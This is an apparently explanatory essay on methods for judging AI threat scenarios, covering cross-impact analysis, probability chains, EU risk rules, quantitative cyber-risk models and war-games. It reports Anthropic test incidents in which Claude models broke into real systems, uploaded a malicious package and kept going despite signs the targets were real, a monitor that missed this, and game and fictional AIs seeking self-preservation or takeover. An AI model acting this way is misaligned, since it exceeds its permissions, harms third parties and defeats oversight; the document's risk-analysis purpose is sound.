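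Only the step from 32 combinations to 13 tested coherence. The eight scenarios that lost the vote had passed the same test as the five that won, so a department that wants to find out where its plan would fail should ask for all 13. It should also ask which pairs of outcomes the team ruled out, because the method chapter doesn't list them. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, so a single bad judgement could have removed a quarter of them. If the team ruled out only pairs, it must have ruled out at least three to remove 19 combinations.

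The scenarios in the updated edition, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, which could rule out too many futures. GO-Science acknowledges that adoption could be low even if AI were very capable, for instance because of laws, organisational habits or restricted access. The 2023 set included a future close to this, with capability at 5 out of 5 and use at 2. A department that worked only from the new set might never test its plans against such a future.

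Lists of values also go out of date. In 2023 the low end of the capability scale included AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026 GO-Science described AI systems that already operated with high autonomy. The low value appears in 16 of the original 32 combinations, so half of them were at least partly obsolete within three years. The update moved the ends of the scales. It also separated job losses from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations.

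### Cross-impact balance analysis

Conditions that can coexist may not last together. A country could keep strict safety testing in the middle of an arms race, but the race would put constant pressure on the testing. *Cross-impact balance analysis* takes such pressures into account. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001, originally for a study of European electricity markets, and set out the mathematics in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009).

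Experts score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To check a combination, analysts add up the scores acting on each factor. The combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative value with a higher total. In symbols, for every factor *j* and every value *l* that it could take:

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

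Here *z*ᵢ is the value of factor *i* in the scenario, and *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*) is how strongly that value pushes factor *j* toward value *l*.

An invented example has three factors with two values each: rivalry between the United States and China (intense or eased), AI progress (fast or slow) and safety testing before release (strict or lax). Each number in the table measures the push towards the value at the top of its column. The opposite value gets the same number with the sign reversed.

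| Condition | Push towards intense rivalry | Push towards fast progress | Push towards strict testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry intense | – | +2 | −2 |
| Rivalry eased | – | −2 | +2 |
| Progress fast | +2 | – | +1 |
| Progress slow | −2 | – | −1 |
| Testing strict | −1 | −1 | – |
| Testing lax | +1 | +1 | – |

The reasoning behind the scores is that intense rivalry leads governments to spend heavily on AI and cut back on tests, which take time. Fast progress makes the rivalry worse, but it also alarms the public, which slightly increases testing. Strict testing delays new systems a little and slightly reassures the other country.

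Suppose a writer proposes a scenario with intense rivalry, fast progress and strict testing. Intense rivalry gets +2 from fast progress and −1 from strict testing, a total of +1, so it holds. Fast progress also holds, with 2 − 1 = +1. But strict testing gets −2 from intense rivalry and +1 from fast progress, a total of −1, while lax testing gets +1. The scenario is therefore inconsistent, and the writer would have to add something that helps keep testing strict.

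If testing becomes lax instead, intense rivalry and fast progress each get +3 and lax testing still gets +1, so the scenario is consistent. The opposite scenario, with eased rivalry, slow progress and strict testing, is also consistent. The other six of the eight combinations are inconsistent. Morphological analysis would probably have kept all eight, because none of them combines values that can't occur together.

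The result depends heavily on the scores. If the experts thought that fast progress would alarm people much more, they might raise its push towards strict testing from +1 to +3. The arms race with strict testing would then be consistent, and the one with lax testing would not. Anyone who uses such a table should vary the doubtful scores and see which scenarios stay consistent. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which uses AI models in place of the experts, describes a version of this method that adds shocks to the scores to test whether scenarios stay consistent when the world departs from the experts' judgements.

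Real tables are much larger. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 that has 11 factors with a total of 45 possible values. These values form 4.05 million combinations, very few of which are stable.

Analysts can also check someone else's scenario by listing its factors, scoring how they influence each other and testing whether the combination is consistent. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, used storylines partly to keep its emissions scenarios consistent. It noted that rapid technological change would fit badly with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes. Yet *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) examined the panel's four main storylines and found that their internal consistency varied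 widely. There is little reason to expect better from a long AI scenario that a few people wrote without scoring these influences.

This consistency check suits long-term futures better than crises. Cascade Institute was looking for states of the world that could persist, but a combination that would last less than a year can still do great harm. Thieves can empty accounts in a weekend. In the invented example, the months in which strict testing gives way to the arms race might be the most dangerous. If a threat scenario fails this check, the reader should ask how long the unstable combination would need to last for the harm to occur.

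### Scenario scrutiny

A table of factors can make it easy to overlook the people who make the choices. Rivalry between two countries eases only if their governments decide to ease it, and each needs a reason. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers a way to check those reasons, though it is meant mainly for policy proposals. The proposer writes a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. It is in equilibrium if every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. Weimer-Jehle's rule, which Weimer-Jehle compares to game theory, is similar but uses scores instead of interests.

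Asking what happens next is a good way to find out whether a strategy is only a slogan. A strategy of beating China to artificial general intelligence, for example, should include what the United States would do with a one-year lead. The Americans might sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different future. Similarly, a plan to retrain office workers for manual jobs has to account for the possibility that AI will soon learn to do those jobs too.

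The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own work this way. It was writing a scenario about how the American government should act as AI became much more capable, and wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Countries that would otherwise be racing have an incentive to cheat, so a robust agreement would need technology to verify that both had stopped, and much of that technology didn't exist. The writers went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. The discovery also changed which policies they considered most urgent in the real world.

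Their other example concerns laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses an AI, Agent-4, to make its research 50 times faster, without being sure that Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but it would give up its lead if it stopped. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it has no apparent effect on this choice. The company is weighing the risk of a lawsuit against losing the race, and the courts that would hear the lawsuit may no longer exist if it loses control of the AI.

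The pause is the more convincing example, because almost any agreement of that kind would need verification, whatever else happened in the scenario. The liability example shows only that the law fails in one scenario. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a different scenario, in which courts still function and the law works, and that liability could be a modest part of a larger package. It advises supporters of modest measures to find a scenario in which the measure matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their default picture of the future to get there. This is good advice, but following it means arguing about the scenario's probability rather than its coherence.

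A commenter on the post objected that asking about equilibrium makes little sense with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to the commenter to come from ego or whim. The commenter argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would shift massively even though the country's interests had hardly changed. A footnote to the post allows for such cases, where actors fail to serve their own interests because of ignorance or poor coordination, for example, but says the scenario should make the reasons explicit.

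That answer seems right but incomplete, since a writer could explain any convenient turn of events by having a president lose his temper. The explanation is more credible if the president is hot-tempered from the start, including in scenes where his temper undermines the writer's preferred policy. Tabletop exercises also help check for convenient behaviour, because each player pursues one actor's interests.

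The AI Futures Project acknowledges drawbacks to writing policies out as stories. A scenario follows one path and doesn't show how confident its writers are in each part, since a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward in a story. Readers also can't tell which details matter to the outcome and may argue about trivial ones. Busy officials need something shorter. Being specific can also make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over.

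The group thinks the biggest risk may be becoming too attached to one scenario, because even a best guess about the future may be unlikely. It suggests adding footnotes and supplementary material, briefly listing the main ideas, asking outsiders to review the story, and writing many scenarios with different starting points. These steps would help, but they take much more work than writing the single page that the group says is better than nothing.

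### Coherent scenarios that contradict each other

The invented cross-impact table left two consistent scenarios, an arms race with lax testing and a calmer world with strict testing. A country can be in at most one of them at a time. Weimer-Jehle's own demonstration of the method also leaves two. Five acquaintances influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Of the 243 (3⁵) possible combinations, only two are consistent: either all five are indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree.

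Both outcomes satisfy the consistency rule, but the starting point can affect which one the group reaches. In Weimer-Jehle's example, Tom starts out indifferent, Nancy and Max are against, and Ray and Helen are in favour. Each round, everyone whose opinion conflicts with the influences on them switches to the opinion those influences favour most. After five rounds the group reaches the split, with Nancy and Max in favour and the other three against. To judge which consistent scenario is likelier, an analyst therefore needs evidence about present conditions and how they are changing, as well as a table of influences.

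Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, even though a coherent story may feel likely. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably reject a bid that lacks them, but wouldn't award the contract just because the firm supplied them.

Ruling out some scenarios makes the remaining ones more likely, though often not by much. If the 32 British combinations had been equally likely, each would have had a probability of about 3.1%. Removing 19 as impossible would have raised each of the other 13 to about 7.7%. In practice they wouldn't be equally likely, but because the 13 exclude one another, their average probability can't be above 7.7%, and some could be well below 1%.

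## Tracing the causal steps and estimating their probability

After a scenario passes the coherence checks, the health ministry still needs to know whether the chance of an attack on several regions is above or below 6.7%, the break-even point for the £40 million fallback. Few people can judge that chance directly. They can usually do better by splitting the scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the estimates. Splitting the scenario helps even without numbers, because it shows which steps the writer skipped and which ones somebody could block.

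Engineers have long traced the causal steps that could lead to nuclear reactor accidents and estimated their probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from one failure, such as a loss of power, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A threat scenario is roughly one path through an event tree.

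### From a story to a chain

Most AI threat scenarios fit a chain with six links: a source of harm, a capability, a motive or malfunction, an opportunity, a failed safeguard and the harm itself. The third link is a motive in scenarios about misuse and a malfunction in scenarios about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. In the hospital scenario, the source of harm is AI agents that can break into computer systems. Such agents already exist, so the officials only have to estimate the probabilities of the other five links. They estimate how likely each link is to happen during the fallback's working life, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.

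| Link | What has to happen | Probability, given the earlier links | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A criminal group obtains AI agents that can attack many hospitals at once. | 0.8 | AI companies, by restricting access and watching for misuse |
| Motive | The group decides to disable hospitals in several regions. | 0.5 | Police, by making such attacks riskier for the criminals |
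| Opportunity | Hospitals in several regions share a weakness that the group can reach. | 0.5 | The ministry, by splitting contracts between suppliers |
| Failed safeguard | Nobody stops the attack before the computers go down. | 0.5 | Hospitals and their suppliers, by monitoring their networks |
| Harm | Without a fallback, the outage causes a loss of about £1,000 million. | 0.5 | The ministry, by buying the fallback |

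The probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. At that probability the fallback would save £30 million on average, £10 million less than it costs. If this were the only way for hospitals to go down, the minister should keep the present arrangements.

A causal chain works well for an attack with a beginning and an end, but poorly for harm that builds up gradually from many causes.

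### Essential steps and incidental details

Suppose the published story says a former hospital technician leads the criminal group, and the officials give this detail a probability of 30%. The probability of the full story then falls from 5% to 1.5%. But the ministry's decision shouldn't change, because paper charts would be just as useful whatever the leader's former job was.

The *conjunction rule* explains the fall. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, so adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. But psychologists have found in experiments that an added detail can make a story *feel* more probable.

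A step is essential if the harm would not occur without it. To find the incidental details, a reader can change each detail in turn and ask whether the harm would still happen and whether the same option would still be best. Both questions are needed because an attack in January might cause the same outage as one in June, but the loss could be much larger if the hospital wards were fuller. The date would then belong in the analysis.

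The research organisation SaferAI has published more detailed rules for building chains in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The paper leaves out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary, and avoids steps that could fail for the same reason as an earlier one. For example, if the hospital officials counted a strong firewall under both opportunity and failed safeguard, they would reduce the probability twice for a single obstacle.

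Splitting a causal chain into small steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows more clearly where to intervene. But Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step forces analysts to name particular ways of completing it, and they will miss some. Experts who estimate different steps may also imagine different attacks, so the product of their estimates might not describe any coherent attack. If a ministry has good records of how often a break-in leads to an outage, it should probably use that frequency and leave the step whole.

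### Other routes to the same harm

The 5% covers only one route. The fallback would help whenever the computers went down in several regions, whatever the cause. A hostile state might attack the hospitals, or an AI agent that maintains their software might malfunction and corrupt the records. Suppose each of these two routes has a 3% probability, would cause a similar loss and is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of the three routes occurs is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97), or 10.6%.

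That is well above the break-even point, and the fallback would now save roughly £64 million on average. Officials would buy it if they considered the whole class of events, but not if they considered only the criminals. They should plan for the whole class, because it matters little which event happens if the same paper charts help in all of them.

The combined probability of the three routes depends on whether they are independent. It would be 11% if no two of them could occur together, but 5% if the other two could occur only when the criminals also succeeded. Routes that rely on the same weakness, such as a shared supplier, will tend to overlap, so the officials should look for common causes before combining the probabilities.

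Listing several routes also helps to compare interventions. The ministry might cut the probability of the opportunity step from 0.5 to 0.25 by splitting its supplier contracts. That would lower the probability of the criminals' route to 2.5%, but if the other two routes didn't depend on the shared supplier, the probability of the whole class would fall only from 10.6% to 8.3%. The fallback reduces the loss from all three routes. Measures near the end of a chain often work against more routes, although those near the start may prevent the attack altogether.

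### The dispute over multiplying steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains the best-known chain of probabilities about AI. Its argument concerns AI systems that can plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. Each premise is about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

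| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
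| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%, though in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Publishing the steps lets readers replace the numbers they disagree with. AI agents can now work on hacking tasks for many hours without help, so a reader in 2026 might reasonably treat the first two premises as certain. Keeping Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four would then give 9.9%.

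At least one of the other four estimates should change too. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to learn how to make such systems safe. If they arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had much less time, so that premise becomes more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks people misjudge the probabilities of successive steps so often that they shouldn't multiply them at all. In a 2016 Facebook post, he called the practice the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. By the time of the post, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while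 prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 at every stage, even though surviving the early stages would show that Trump was stronger than Silver had thought.

The hospital officials could make the same mistake. When they estimate whether the safeguards will fail and how bad the outage will be, they may picture an ordinary criminal gang instead of one that has already found a way into hospitals in several regions. If the correct probability for each of these last two steps were 0.7 instead of 0.5, this route alone would have a probability of 9.8%, enough to justify the fallback.

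Yudkowsky describes two further errors. People forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome, as the ministry would if it considered only criminals. They also tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 0.7 each give a combined probability of less than 3%, and a sceptic who wants a lower number can add more steps.

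Carlsmith discusses all these problems. The report describes its 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and suggests adding a percentage point or two. An appendix condenses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept the versions consistent. In a more revealing check, Carlsmith used low and high estimates for each premise and got totals from about 1% to about 40%.

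Others defended the method itself. Yudkowsky had picked out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional and that the alternative routes were much less likely. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said its best forecasters used this approach all the time. Another commenter sided with Yudkowsky. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that getting and staying frozen would go well, but if it did, the commenter argued, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Few people could make that kind of adjustment properly across some thirty steps.

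Yudkowsky seems right about the errors but too quick to give up the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and a single overall guess hides the same errors. Adding up routes can mislead in the opposite direction. An official who wanted the fallback could list ten independent routes at 3% each and arrive at 26%. A sensible precaution is to estimate the total directly from past outages before building the chain. If the two figures are far apart, at least one needs more work.

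### Risk scenarios under the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models now have a legal reason to trace such causal chains. The European Union's AI Act requires them to assess "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

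Companies that follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They then set out the ways the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. After a serious incident, they must also report the chain of events that led to it.

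The chapter's list of possible sources of risk covers most of a causal chain. It includes what a model can do, whether it tends to ignore laws or resist changes to its goals, which tools it can reach, how many people want to misuse it and how easily they could remove its safeguards. But a company doesn't have to estimate each step. It chooses an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and may express the final estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". The Commission expects "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report that nobody agrees on what those methods are.

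A causal chain without probabilities can still be informative. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) lists seven steps that somebody planning a biological attack would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concludes that ESM3, an AI model used in biology, could make four of them easier. A regulator can learn from this which steps to examine, but not how much easier each would become or whether one of the other three would still stop almost everyone.

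A scenario can't be more likely than its least likely necessary step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) distinguishes the stages of a biological attack that need information, which AI can supply, from those that need physical work or practical skill. If one physical stage had only a 1% chance of success, the whole attack would have at most a 1% chance, however much AI helped with the other stages. But doubling the chance of success at any other stage would still double the total, which matters if the attack could kill millions. Automated laboratories may also make the physical stages easier, and the paper's indicators include no direct measure of the final stage.

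### How quantitative models estimate each step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine SaferAI models that put a number on every step, each for a different kind of cyberattack. The models calculate the expected damage in a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 20 groups each try twice a year, with a 1% chance of success and £50 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is £20 million a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage would rise to £80 million. A scenario that follows a single attack could include the higher chance of success but would miss the extra attempts.

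The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past incidents, official statistics and expert review. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and the false figures may have been easy to spot.

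Experts then estimate how much AI changes each factor. They look at a hacking exercise from a standard test, suppose that an AI model can solve it but nothing harder, and judge how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. They answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again, giving a range as well as a best guess. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a range for the total damage.

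Nine human experts did this for one of the nine attacks. For the rest, the researchers used AI models to simulate experts. The simulated probabilities were close to the human ones, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, so a minister couldn't simply compare them with a break-even probability. Comparing the steps may be more useful for now, because it suggests where defenders should look first.

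Isolating one step is sometimes enough. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, experts estimated the chance that a worm (a self-spreading computer program) would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to create such worms was widely available. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show how likely that assumption is, but readers can combine it with their own estimate of that likelihood.

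Yudkowsky's worry about related steps also applies to these models. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, write that most current models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose that two steps each have a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and both values are equally likely. If the two probabilities are unrelated, the chance of completing both steps is 25% on average. If better AI would raise both together, so that they are either both 0.8 or both 0.2, the chance is 34%, the average of 64% and 4%.

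A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which factors influence which others, can represent these links, but it needs many more estimates. A step that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, and each may need its own probability. The standard version also can't represent feedback, such as hospitals improving their defences after an attack and criminals then changing their methods.

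### What an incident shows about one step

Real events can replace some of this guesswork, as long as the analyst specifies which step they concern. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

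For the hospital scenario, this is strong evidence about capability. Each test ran for 10 to 34 hours, and the models gained access to real systems without human help, though none attacked many organisations in a coordinated way. The officials already thought the capability step likely, so even raising its probability from 0.8 to 1 would increase the probability of the criminals' route only from 5% to 6.25%, still below the break-even point. A routine audit showing that nearly all hospitals depended on one supplier might raise the probability of the opportunity step from 0.5 to 0.9, and that of the route from 5% to 9%.

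The testers had set the task in these incidents, so the incidents aren't evidence of criminals' motives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes malicious users' attempts to use Claude for cyber operations, fraud and other purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that people want to misuse such models, but not how many of them would choose to shut down hospitals in several regions.

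The incidents also don't show that the usual safeguards fail, because the models ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of these products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated.

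The incidents bear most directly on another kind of scenario, in which an AI agent causes harm by malfunctioning. Even there, how to interpret them depends on why the models acted as they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

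In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These probabilities are conditional on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so they can't be used as estimates of the chance of a malfunction in ordinary use.

Counting incidents doesn't give that chance either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven test runs in which a model broke into a real system, or one per 69 million transcripts. But many of the transcripts came from other kinds of work. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or one per 23,500 transcripts. To apply either rate to an agent that maintains hospital software, the officials would have to know how often the agent faced a task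 it couldn't finish within its permissions, and whether anything would stop it from exceeding them.

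## Testing the scenario in a war-game

The health officials drew up their chain of steps alone, so the criminals in it do only what the officials thought of. In a *war-game*, other people play the criminals, the software suppliers and the hospital managers, and their choices determine what happens next. Most games about AI are *tabletop exercises*, in which the players sit together and talk through their moves.

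Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run American crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent in a war-game can think of a few of them. Suppose the player in charge of the criminals finds out about the ministry's printed drug lists and has an AI agent alter the doses before shutting the computers down, so that the wards print the wrong ones. The officials' chain of events doesn't include this step, which matters for the £40 million because a fallback that spreads errors averts less of the loss.

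Opponents also make convenient behaviour less likely, since somebody playing a company will usually want something in return before sharing its secrets.

### Setting up a game and playing it again

The question should be narrow enough for a few hours of play to help answer it. "What if criminals used AI against hospitals?" is too broad. The ministry could instead ask whether wards could work on paper for two weeks if the attackers knew about this fallback in advance. Playing that out would test the officials' expectation that the fallback will avert 60% of the loss.

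The question a game is meant to answer determines its roles. Before running *AGI Animals Wargame*, a game for animal-welfare campaigners, its organisers ran the AI Futures Project's exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. They then wrote a new starting point and assigned roles such as meat companies, makers of alternative proteins and funders. The hospital game would need criminals, suppliers, ward managers and the ministry. The best person to play the criminals is probably a security tester who doesn't care whether the ministry buys the fallback.

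Each player should know only what the real actor would know. The ministry might see hospitals going offline, for example, but not learn until later that somebody is attacking them. The rules fix how much time a turn covers and who decides whether a disputed move works. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version of the AI Futures Project's game in which a turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on disputed moves and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. These rulings can decide a game. One person who had played two different AI games wanted accurate responses to the players' cleverer strategies, but felt the game masters had time only for quick, improvised calls.

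A note-taker should write down each choice with the player's reason for it. If the players acting as criminals attack a single region because one ransom is easier to collect than ten, the officials have grounds to lower the 0.5 they gave to the motive step. A choice made because the session was running late is not evidence of how real criminals would act.

The organisers then run the game again with one condition changed, preferably with new players who haven't heard how the first game went. For example, they might let the ward staff practise on paper beforehand. They then revise the scenario, adding the steps that players discovered and reconsidering those that no player wanted to take.

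The revision can change the decision. Suppose the officials conclude from the game that too few staff can work on paper, and that the fallback would avert only 30% of the loss by any route. The break-even point would then be 13.3%, above the 10.6% chance of all three routes combined, so the fallback would no longer pay for itself unless the ministry also trained more people. The game can only raise this possibility. Measuring the share of the loss that paper charts avert would require drills on actual wards.

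### Games about a race to advanced AI

A group of academics began developing the game *Intelligence Rising* in 2019. Players run the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. The facilitators saw AI races destabilise the game's world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

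According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. This claim is too strong, because the designers had players run rival governments and companies, which made some kind of race likely from the start. The players' trouble keeping agreements is more informative, because they could have chosen to keep them. Even so, facilitators' experience is better evidence of what players tried than of how often real governments would do the same.

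The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a similar four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in writing *AI 2027*. The group's exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last moment in its story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction.

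Most of the games end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few have escalated to a third world war. All these results depend on an assumed starting point. The Montréal session moves it to January 2028 and recommends *AI 2027* as background reading. Players who have just read that scenario may partly reproduce its plot, so thirty games among its readers are not independent tests of it.

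One participant has described two versions of the exercise that were nearly the same except for which government was unusually competent and worried. In the first, it was the American government, which led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, it was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less international influence, so it had little to offer an American side that didn't want a deal.

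This suggests that a pause may depend on which country proposes it, an idea worth testing in more games. But the participant was comparing one game of each kind, and another player thought China could have bargained more boldly, so the difference may have come from the players. The AIs in the second game also gained a lot through persuasion, and the participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive.

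Playing an AI is harder than playing a general when the AI is meant to be much smarter than the player. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing an AI whose values, set by a dice roll, put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. The AI was supposed to become much smarter than any human, and Adler concedes that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than Adler did. Games may therefore understate what such an AI could do, although a facilitator can overcorrect by letting any clever-sounding plan succeed. The hospital game has less of this problem, since human criminals would still choose the target and the timing.

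### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises on advanced AI are shorter, and nobody plays the opponent. RAND publishes the results in a series of reports titled *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with 11 to 14 participants playing the senior officials who advise the American president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't tell who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

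The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, so they asked for faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for measures that would help in every case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

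Many of the players wanted backup systems too. The same reasoning supports the hospital fallback, which would help whatever caused the outage. But the players' preference doesn't show that the £40 million would be well spent. The designers had already decided that the computers would fail, and people who ask for backups in a two-hour exercise don't have to cut another programme to pay for them.

The second turn follows whatever the players choose in the first, so the exercise is only partly a war-game. It can show how officials might respond to an attack, but not whether the attack would happen or how an attacker would adapt. Because the format is simple, busy officials can take part without preparation and RAND can repeat it with many groups. Rich Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

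Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice in another scenario, Two Moonshots, depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. Two officials could therefore give opposite advice without disagreeing about any event in the scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus made with the help of AI. They propose capabilities that include better biological surveillance and ways to monitor the spread of the technology.

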